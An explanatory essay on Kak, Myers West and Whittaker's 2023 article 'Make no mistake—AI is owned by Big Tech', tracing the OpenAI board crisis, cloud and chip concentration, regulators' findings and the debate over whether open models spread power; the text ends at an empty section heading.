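# "Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech" (Kak, Myers West and Whittaker, 2023)

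## The article, its authors and the OpenAI crisis

"Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech" is an opinion article published in MIT Technology Review on 5 December 2023. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2023) argue that a few large technology companies control what developers need to build and sell large-scale AI, and that this lets those companies control how the technology develops. By "Big Tech" they mean chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but also Meta. The article appeared two weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reinstated the chief executive its board had dismissed. The authors treat that episode as proof of an argument they had been making for years.

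### The authors and the AI Now Institute

All three authors belonged to the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit in New York that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that make it. Whittaker founded it with the researcher Kate Crawford in 2017, while still working at Google. She left Google in 2019, after helping to organise staff protests there, and since 2022 has been president of Signal, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app. In December 2023 Kak was the institute's executive director and Myers West its managing director; the institute now lists them as co-executive directors. All three had advised the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition, on AI. The article reflects this background in treating AI as an industry with suppliers, customers and bottlenecks, and it barely discusses what the models can do.

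The article's thesis was already some months old. In the magazine's version, the words "there is no AI without Big Tech" link to the AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape*, an April 2023 report by Kak and Myers West. In October, Kak (2023) told a committee of the US Congress that privacy law is AI regulation, and warned of a "race to the bottom" in which consumer privacy and competition would be the collateral damage. The December article also uses the phrase "race to the bottom", to describe companies releasing systems before they are ready.

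### Compute, cloud providers and base models

These authors care so much about data centres because products like ChatGPT depend on them. The developer first trains a base model, a large general-purpose model on which it or others can build many products. Training means feeding the model enormous amounts of text, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting its internal numbers after each error so that the next prediction is slightly better. The calculation runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres. People in the industry call this computing capacity "compute". The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that the finished model also uses compute every time someone types in a question.

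Few companies own that many chips. The rest rent computing power over the internet from cloud providers. According to Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate this market, and customers can find it difficult and costly to switch. Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them.

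The developer then has to sell the model. It can charge other businesses for access or put the model inside software that people already use, and the cloud providers are well placed to do both. In *Big AI*, a study of the cloud business, van der Vlist et al. (2024) found that the large technology firms had built infrastructure, models and applications into their cloud offerings, along with marketplaces where outside developers trade. A start-up may therefore rent its machines from a company that also owns part of the start-up, runs the marketplace where it sells its model, and offers a competing model there.

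### The crisis at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit but could not raise enough money that way. In 2019 it set up a company in which investors could own equity, while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had to agree that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft became by far the largest investor but had no seat on the board. Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*, put Microsoft's stake in the for-profit branch at 49 percent.

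The board voted on Thursday 16 November to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It announced the decision the next day. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors said they removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost his position as board chairman and resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the dismissal "a minute" before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

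On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft declared that it remained committed to Murati and her team. But Fortune relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening the board with lawsuits and the loss of computing resources. This is the only point in the episode at which compute appears as a means of pressure, and it remains a reported plan, since Axios's timeline of the week doesn't include any such threat.

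Late on Sunday 19 November, California time, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. (It was already Monday on the east coast, which is probably why Raconteur dates the hire to 20 November and Axios to the 19th.) OpenAI's board meanwhile replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

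In an open letter on Monday, the staff called on the board to resign and threatened to leave if it did not. By that evening, 95 percent of roughly 770 employees had reportedly signed (Tech Brew, 2023). The signatories wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

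On 21 November OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software firm Salesforce, would chair a new board. Its other members would be the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board. The company completed the arrangement on 29 November. In messages to staff that OpenAI published that day, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee, and Taylor confirmed that the board would include a "non-voting observer" for Microsoft. NDTV explained that an observer may attend meetings and see confidential information but cannot vote, even on the choice of directors. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker described this role a little loosely when they wrote a week later that Microsoft "now has a seat on OpenAI's board, albeit a nonvoting one".

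### The argument in order

The article is short and polemical, and it does not clearly separate the steps of its argument. The summary below sets out Kak, Myers West and Whittaker's argument step by step, quoting them where the wording matters.

1. AI developers depend on a few firms. So long as the industry pursues "larger- and larger-scale AI systems", the authors hold, "there is no AI without Big Tech". Start-ups, new entrants and even research labs train their systems on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and reach customers through the same three companies. Many start-ups simply license a model from one of them, or from a partner of theirs, and put a new name on it. The firms gained this position over a decade of dominating online platforms and of what the authors call the surveillance business model, in which a company gathers data on its users, profits from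 it, and so attracts more users and more data. They also shape what researchers in the field have an incentive to work on.

2. This concentration does harm outside the market. Reliance on "a few unaccountable corporate actors" for basic infrastructure is, for the authors, a problem for democracy, for culture and for people's capacity to decide things for themselves. They cite the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles in political campaigns. Concentration also creates single points of failure, which they count as a security threat. For financial stability they rely on Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who had warned that if much of finance came to rest on a small number of models, one failure could spread through the whole system.

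3. The OpenAI crisis proves the point. Microsoft was "blindsided", moved to protect its investment, rallied behind Altman and offered to "acquihire" the defectors, which means acquiring a company's people without buying the company. The authors' lesson is that "those with the money make the rules". Underneath lay a trade: OpenAI licensed its models, including GPT-4, exclusively to Microsoft and got access to Microsoft's computing infrastructure in return. Others who want to build base models have "little alternative" to a deal with one of the three. Altman's own search for Saudi and Emirati money, for a hardware venture to rival Nvidia, shows the authors that insiders know this. Nvidia, with its "near monopoly" on the most advanced training chips, is in their account a further choke point.

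4. "Open" AI offers no way out by itself. The authors put the term in quotation marks because people apply it to systems as unlike as Meta's LLaMA-2, which they call comparatively closed, and the Pythia models of the research group EleutherAI, which they call maximally open. They grant that openness can bring transparency, reuse and extension. But many open projects run on computing credits or revenue-sharing deals with the large firms, and those firms have long known how to profit from open-source software.

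5. Nobody has a clear business model for AI apart from the sale of cloud services. Systems can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and develop, and so far, the authors write, the dependable return comes from bundling AI with cloud infrastructure. Their second example after Microsoft is Amazon, whose marketplace for AI models operates on Amazon Web Services. Amazon had also agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which pledged in turn to use Amazon's in-house chip, Trainium.

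6. Government policy often strengthens the same firms. In the week before the article Microsoft had announced a £2.5 billion investment in British cloud infrastructure, to the prime minister's applause, while the UK's competition regulator was investigating the cloud market. The authors call the investment "a clear attempt to blunt" that investigation. They infer the motive from the timing and offer no document for it.

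7. Hence governments should act against concentration directly. The article's closing proposals, in the summary by Best of AI's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, are transparency mandates, liability regimes and a forced separation between the business layers of AI, so that a company could not use its hold on infrastructure to win the market for models and applications. The line that the magazine set under the headline gives the warning behind them: the large companies will otherwise "leverage their position to set the policy agenda for AI", a sentence that Just Tech's *Make No Mistake—AI Is Owned by Big Tech* reproduces.

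The headline is stronger than the text. "Owned" suggests that Big Tech holds the AI companies, which was not quite true on the figures of the time, even at OpenAI. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker make a claim about inputs, writing that the large firms "own and control the ingredients necessary to develop and deploy large-scale AI". People who quote the slogan tend to drop two qualifications. The first limits the claim to the current pursuit of scale, so a cheaper way to build capable systems would weaken it. The second is the phrase "with vanishingly few exceptions", though the next sentence begins with "All", which leaves no room for exceptions such as Meta, which trains its models in its own data centres.

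Kak, Myers West and Whittaker write that the "true leverage" of Big Tech is "the combination of its computing power, data, and vast market reach". They don't list skilled staff, although summaries often add them. Longterm Wiki, for instance, describes the article as being about "compute, talent, data, and infrastructure dependencies". The omission is a small problem for premise 3, because the most visible pressure on OpenAI's board came from about 700 employees who were ready to quit, and it is debatable whether the week showed Microsoft's control or the employees'.

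Kak, Myers West and Whittaker mention "pushback" against their thesis and turn at once to investors, who have moved from one fashion to the next (Web3, the metaverse, now AI) and want high valuations before they sell. That may well explain why some investors dislike the argument, but it doesn't answer the objection that the market is more competitive than the authors allow.

### An early reader

The technology writer Dwayne Monroe based a sympathetic essay, *Silicon Landlords*, on the article. The Nation (2023) published it on 19 December, two weeks after the article appeared. Monroe quotes two long passages, on dependence and on leverage, and disputes neither. As a check on the claim that developers have little alternative to the three companies, he refers readers to Microsoft's page for its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives smaller organisations access to models they could never afford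 to build. The page shows what Microsoft sells, but the claim also needs evidence that nobody else sells something comparable.

Monroe adds a historical argument. HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came in its fictional biography from a laboratory at the University of Illinois. Monroe writes that this seemed a natural origin in the 1960s, when universities and government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for most AI research. He does not idealize the period, since Cold War aims were always a factor, but public scrutiny of the funding and direction of research was at least possible. He thinks that possibility has gone now that private companies pay. With reservations, he borrows the economist Yanis Varoufakis's idea that the largest technology firms live on rent by placing themselves between people and the things they need and charging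 for access, which is why his title refers to landlords.

He is also much more dismissive of the technology than Kak, Myers West and Whittaker are. He calls ChatGPT a text calculator and the companies' products "narrow systems", descriptions that progress since 2023 has made outdated. His argument about ownership does not depend on them. If anything, who profits from the models matters more as they become more capable. He points to the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent research group, and the EU's AI Act, which he considers flawed, as glimpses of a different approach. He also calls for democratic control of the industry but does not say what form it should take.

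## Does Big Tech own AI? The argument from dependence

The word "owned" in the article's headline can mean four things. A large company may hold shares in an AI developer, have a decisive say in what the developer does, supply something it cannot get from anyone else, or take most of the profit. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a power company can be vital to a factory without holding shares in it, and a shareholder with a large minority stake can lose every vote.

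Most of Kak, Myers West and Whittaker's evidence is about supply. OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusive licences in exchange for the use of its machines, developers lack alternatives to three cloud providers, and Nvidia dominates the market for training chips. These facts suggest that developers buy from firms they would struggle to replace. The evidence about shareholdings is weaker. Microsoft had a 49 percent stake, by Crouse's figure, in a company that a nonprofit board controlled, and Amazon bought a minority stake in Anthropic. The evidence that Big Tech has a decisive say comes almost wholly from one week in November 2023. On profit, they observe that nobody had a clear business model apart from selling cloud services. This shows where revenue went, but they give no figures for what the cloud providers had left after paying for their data centres.

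However, a supplier can gain influence over those it supplies. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a think-tank study, describes several ways this can happen. A large firm's venture-capital arm can invest in a start-up, get preferential access to its knowledge and steer its research. Cloud credits, which are grants of computing time, can also influence what start-ups and academics work on, for instance by encouraging them to build applications on the donor's own models.

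### How the resources are said to reinforce one another

The article attributes Big Tech's leverage to computing power, data and market reach. The AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape*, published eight months earlier, lists a "geopolitical advantage" in place of market reach. There, Kak and Myers West count skilled staff as part of computing power, since few engineers can use large clusters efficiently.

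The resources reinforce one another. Search engines, online shops and social networks bring in users, who generate data and revenue. The revenue pays for data centres, which are cheaper per unit of computing when they are large. A firm with data centres can train large models and sell them to its existing customers, who then supply more data and revenue. A start-up without data centres has to rent them, so part of what it earns or raises helps pay for a large firm's next data centre. Kak and Myers West therefore call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", competing with each other to be acquired by a large firm. As an example of how a firm can use this position, they cite Microsoft's threat in March 2023 to restrict access to Bing search data for customers who built rival AI products. Governments also help the large firms, because politicians who see AI companies as assets in a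 contest with China want to support them and hesitate to restrain them.

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) extends the argument to the research agenda. Whittaker argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. If so, academics who want to work on modern AI need corporate resources, which gives the companies influence over what researchers study and what they find out about the companies. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. The article links to this essay for its claim that large firms set the incentives in the field. It also links to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), which found that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from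 21 percent in 2004.

Whittaker's claim about breakthroughs is too strong. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), a later paper she co-wrote, describes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that persuaded many researchers to pursue scale. Graduate students trained it on graphics chips, and this clever use of modest hardware beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors with a far larger budget. Its creators did expect faster chips and bigger datasets to improve it further. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was also a new idea, though it came from Google, which helps her case about who sets the agenda.

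Data looks like the weakest part of the loop. Records of what people click and buy are useful for targeting advertisements, but language models learn mostly from text, and OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders in the field without a search engine or a social network. Kak and Myers West had earlier claimed a data advantage only for consumer products, but the article drops that limit.

Big Tech's market reach has also turned out to matter less than the article implied. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it built that audience largely through its own app. Many business customers, though, buy access to models through their cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough measure of these sales. The chips that cloud providers use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers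 would add about a quarter to OpenAI's compute, and the proportion for Anthropic is similar. The clouds are an important sales channel for both developers, but probably not the main one.

### Who holds the compute

The thesis is strongest on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, soon after the article came out. The data miss some chips, but the share moved in the direction Kak, Myers West and Whittaker predicted. Meta holds roughly a tenth of the world total, so the article's three firms, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, hold at most about 60 percent. Google has about a quarter, far more than any other company.

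Developers can use computing power they don't own. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Developer | Compute used (90 percent range) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Parent company |
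| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Parent company, some rented |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so the cloud providers had many other customers.

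### What the OpenAI crisis proves

*Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* argues that the crisis shows Microsoft exerting "its quiet but firm dominance" over OpenAI. "Dominance" is an odd word here, because the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Microsoft could not stop the dismissal, but it could make the decision unworkable by offering jobs to Altman and the staff.

The staff's threat to leave was just as important, and the two are hard to separate. Microsoft would still have had a licence to OpenAI's existing models without the staff, but few of the people who knew how to build the next one. More than 700 people would have needed another employer with enough compute to continue their work if Microsoft hadn't been there, and there weren't many. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at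 about $86 billion. The episode is good evidence that a large supplier can undo a decision it dislikes when the developer's workforce agrees with the supplier, but poor evidence that it can direct the developer day to day or could have won against a workforce that sided with the board.

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker also predicted that other small companies would see what happens when a big firm "decides to flex", and fall in line. But Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and the leading start-ups looked for more suppliers. If their managers learned a lesson about dependence from that week, they seem to have responded by relying less on any one company.

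### OpenAI after the exclusive deal

OpenAI spent two years loosening its arrangement with Microsoft, which is at the centre of the article, and made concessions to Microsoft to do so. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the change and held a stake of about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with compute.

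Six months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) published terms that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, although Azure remains the primary one. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The rate is 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026).

By then Amazon had committed $50 billion to a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, alongside $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI enlarged a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon will receive far more from OpenAI in cloud fees than it invested, if OpenAI can pay, but Amazon must first build and power the data centres.

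Big Tech therefore owns a smaller share of OpenAI than it did in 2023. Amazon has about 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, the round alone would have cut its holding to about 23 percent, and the two companies together would own about 28 percent.

The flow of money is close to what the article foresaw. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, though Prior stresses that Microsoft does not disclose how much of this is profit. The next quarter alone brought $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.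 This revenue also makes Microsoft dependent on OpenAI, which Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, treats as a serious risk for Microsoft. That dependence gives Microsoft strong reasons not to use the leverage it has over OpenAI.

### Anthropic, xAI and ByteDance

Anthropic has spread its computing purchases across suppliers more widely. Amazon doubled its investment in the company to $8 billion in 2024. Google held 14 percent in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat, according to court filings that the New York Times obtained. Anthropic trains and runs its models on AI chips from Amazon (Trainium), Google (TPUs) and Nvidia. In April 2026 it expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent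 of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

Taken literally, the article counts a developer with several competing suppliers as dependent, because it says developers must work with Microsoft, Google or Amazon and doesn't say they must work with only one. Myers West's general position was also that any developer working at scale depends on a few firms, and the AI Now Institute quotes her as saying "there really isn't a path out of it". On that reading, Anthropic is still dependent. It could not replace Amazon quickly, because spare capacity is scarce and Amazon's Indiana campus alone held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s for it at the end of 2025. Google is its supplier, shareholder and competitor.

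But dependence alone doesn't establish the article's conclusion that those with the money make the rules. To make rules for Anthropic, a supplier must be able to threaten it credibly, and a threat from Amazon is weaker if Google would welcome the business. The suppliers would therefore have to act together, or at least want the same thing. They may agree on some questions, such as whether the industry should keep buying ever more compute, but they are unlikely to agree on which cloud Anthropic should favour. Having several suppliers therefore removes most of any one supplier's power over developers, who still depend on the suppliers as a group. Anthropic may slightly reduce even that dependence, since it reportedly planned to buy large numbers of TPUs outright in 2026 (Epoch AI).

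xAI is the awkward case for the article. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it trains mainly in data centres of its own. Now part of SpaceX, it rents capacity to Anthropic and even to Google. No other example so plainly contradicts the claim that "all" developers rely on the three cloud providers. It does less damage to the broader worry about concentrated power, since the way out required one of the world's richest men, very large sums and a great many Nvidia chips.

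Chinese companies are another kind of exception. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds its own models and has its own cloud business. It fits the article's loop well, with platform profits paying for compute and models, except that the platform is Chinese. It is also a customer of Microsoft. According to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft was apparently willing to annoy OpenAI by selling its technology to a rival, which it could do because of its licence, not its shares. DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese developer, is closer to an outsider. The hedge fund High-Flyer finances it, and it trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, so it depended on Nvidia but not on the American clouds.

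### What the competition authorities found

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could restrict other firms' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors lack. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

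The UK's Competition and Markets Authority came closest to answering whether Big Tech has a decisive say over AI companies. In March 2025 it closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI without opening a merger investigation. It believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. Its September 2024 decision on Amazon and Anthropic leaves open how much influence Amazon had, because the authority lacked jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and the two companies' combined market share too low.

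The same authority was much more critical of the cloud market. In July 2025 it completed the inquiry that the article accuses Microsoft of trying to weaken, and found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure. It also found that technical obstacles and fees for moving data discouraged customers from switching, and that Microsoft's software licences put rival clouds at a disadvantage. In November 2025 the European Commission began to investigate whether both companies' cloud services should fall under its strictest rules for large platforms. The authorities' findings fit a narrower version of the article's thesis, in which the cloud market is concentrated and Big Tech influences AI developers without controlling them.

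### The economists' objection

Many economists see a competitive market in AI models. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, which addresses the general thesis and not the article, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that the high fixed cost of training could concentrate the market later. Events since then have strengthened the case that the market is competitive. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A start-up could hardly grow that fast in a market that the incumbents had closed to newcomers. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than Anthropic does, yet both sell its models to their customers. Anthropic's revenue growth also undercuts the AI Now Institute's claim, in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, that there is "little market demand" for AI.

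But developers can compete on models even if the cloud is concentrated, just as airlines compete for passengers while buying engines from a few manufacturers. This rivalry may even make cloud providers richer, because each developer needs more compute to keep up with the others. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. So the economists are probably right that the market for models is competitive, and Kak, Myers West and Whittaker are probably right that the cloud market is concentrated.

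Neither side has yet shown who will take the profit. The largest cloud companies now spend most of their operating profits on chips and data centres, so their high revenue from AI developers may not turn into profit. Bargaining power could also shift towards the developers. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent of it, and the cloud providers would depend on two customers for most of their AI business.

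## Why "open" AI is said not to spread power

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker reject, in a single paragraph of their article, the idea that open models will loosen Big Tech's hold on AI. Many people expect this because a start-up that downloads a finished model for free needs neither a licence from OpenAI nor the money to train its own. Whittaker and Myers West had already made the case against it at length with David Gray Widder, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), examined what outsiders can do with an "open" AI system and what they still have to get from a large company. The journal Nature published a revised version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), which reached the same conclusion, that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI".

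### Transparency, reusability and extensibility

According to Widder and colleagues, openness can offer transparency, reusability and extensibility. Transparency means outsiders can examine a system's code, documentation and training data. Reusability means they have the files and the legal permission to use them. Extensibility means they can build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it, or training it briefly on more examples from one field, such as law or medicine.

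Companies call a system open even if it offers only one of these. Widder and colleagues use the term just as broadly and include claims they regard as "borderline dishonest", because those claims also influence politicians and the public.

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker contrast LLaMA-2, which Meta had just released, with GPT-Neo, from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Anyone can download either model, but Meta wrote its own licence for LLaMA-2 and disclosed little about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said LLaMA-2 was not open source. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under a standard open-source licence, published details of its training, and trained it on the Pile, a collection of text that anyone can inspect.

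EleutherAI's models were open but limited in scale. The group trained its later Pythia models, the article's example of maximal openness, on at most about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while Google reportedly used 3.6 trillion for PaLM-2. EleutherAI also relied on donations and sponsorship, some from Google.

### Which of the five resources can be opened

Widder and colleagues list five resources that go into a large AI system: software frameworks, compute, data, labour and trained models. The frameworks, data and models are files that people can copy at almost no cost, but nobody can copy chips or labour.

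Almost all frameworks, the toolkits of ready-made code that developers use to build models, are already open. The two main ones in 2023 were Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Both companies still paid for much of the work on their frameworks and gained from it. Google designed TensorFlow to run easily on its own TPU chips, so developers who learned the free software could more easily move on to renting Google's hardware.

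Openness does least to widen access to compute, and serving a model to the public can take even more compute than training it. Even open software may leave users dependent on a single supplier. OpenAI released Triton as an open alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips, but in 2023 Triton worked only on Nvidia chips.

Training data is partly open. The Pile and Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, are free to use, but raw web text needs a lot of selection and cleaning. The BigScience research project combined 498 datasets to train its open model, BLOOM.

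Companies reveal very little about the labour behind "open" AI. Workers label data, rate a model's answers and filter out disturbing material, often for low pay. Widder and colleagues point out that critics rarely count this secrecy as a lack of openness.

Trained models are the easiest of the five to share, but whoever trained a model has already chosen its data and shaped its behaviour. Widder and colleagues call these "editorial" decisions and think fine-tuning leaves most of them in place.

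### How companies have profited from open source

The paper also argues from four historical cases. In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in Linux, a free operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google released its Android phone system openly in 2007. Developers wrote apps for it, the apps attracted users, and Google became one of the two companies that dominate mobile operating systems. In 2019 Amazon began selling its own version of the open-source database MongoDB as a cloud service, after MongoDB's chief had complained that cloud companies took the value of open software and gave nothing back. Meta released PyTorch publicly in 2017, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later told investors that the industry's use of PyTorch made it easier to integrate outside work into Meta's products.

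In the same way, outsiders improved Meta's first LLaMA model after it leaked in 2023. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had "effectively garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor".

These cases show that large companies can profit from open source, but not always that it entrenches them. IBM's money helped a free system compete with the most powerful software company of the time, and Android gave Apple a serious rival. Each company earned its money from something other than the free software, such as advertising or cloud services, which the free software made more valuable. In AI, the obvious equivalent is compute, so the argument about openness depends heavily on who owns the data centres.

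### Necessary but not sufficient

Widder and colleagues conclude that maximal openness is "a necessary condition" for a level playing field in AI but "not a sufficient condition". Almost all their evidence supports the claim that openness is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is less obvious than they assume, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely with closed models. But a market can be competitive without being level, and their rivalry does little to help a newcomer without billions of dollars.

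Kak, Myers West and Whittaker take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general, and they accept that the most open systems allow some kinds of auditing. But they warn that relying on open source alone "could make things far worse". In a footnote, they add that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratized.

### What defenders of openness reply

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo had written that "We have entered an era of LLM [large language model] democratization". They argued that small open models worked well and that people could customise one on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. Widder and colleagues accept these facts but object that people who customise a model still depend on whoever trained it, and on rented machines once they have many users. Schneier has since moved closer to their view of the industry. *Trust Issues* (Schneier and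 Sanders, 2024) describes AI as a creative field "largely captured by U.S. venture capitalists, private equity, and Big Tech".

In an article opposing the licensing of AI developers, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defended open models as a source of diversity. They argued that if everyone relies on a few closed models, everyone inherits the same faults. Widder and colleagues reply that AI is already this uniform, and that a handful of popular open models would be just as much of a single point of failure. This reply is partly right, because users of an open model do share its faults. But each user can repair their own copy, while customers of a closed model have to wait for the vendor.

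Open Future, a European think tank, agrees with the diagnosis but is more hopeful. In Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that openness can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. They want the European Union to pay for public computing infrastructure and to support data commons, shared collections of data with rules that protect the people who created the data. They insist that any alternative to Big Tech's AI must still be open. Open Future then invited the paper's authors to a discussion, and its account of that discussion, *AI and the Commons* (2024), describes openness as an incomplete solution but "worth preserving".

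The AI Now Institute has also published an essay that calls meaningful openness "a key component of public interest AI". The essay recommends public compute, open licences as a condition of public funding, and much stronger enforcement of competition law. This position is compatible with that of Widder and colleagues, who want similar policies and differ mainly on how much openness can achieve before governments adopt them.

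They differ more over data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, as an example of what open AI makes possible. Widder and colleagues cite what is almost certainly the same broadcaster, Te Hiku Media, as a warning. Te Hiku has written that giving away its data would allow its people to be "colonised digitally", since most of them lack the resources to benefit from open technology. Its licence therefore keeps control of the recordings with the communities that provided them, which suggests that openness at one level may depend on restrictions at another.

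### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2023. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail the best closed models, using a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

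The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model, so the gap on release day is the fairer comparison over time. That gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. By this measure, open models are keeping pace, but there is little sign that they are catching up for good.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, is more optimistic. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, but finds that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in under a year. Both comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

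### What outsiders can do with Kimi K3.1 Pro

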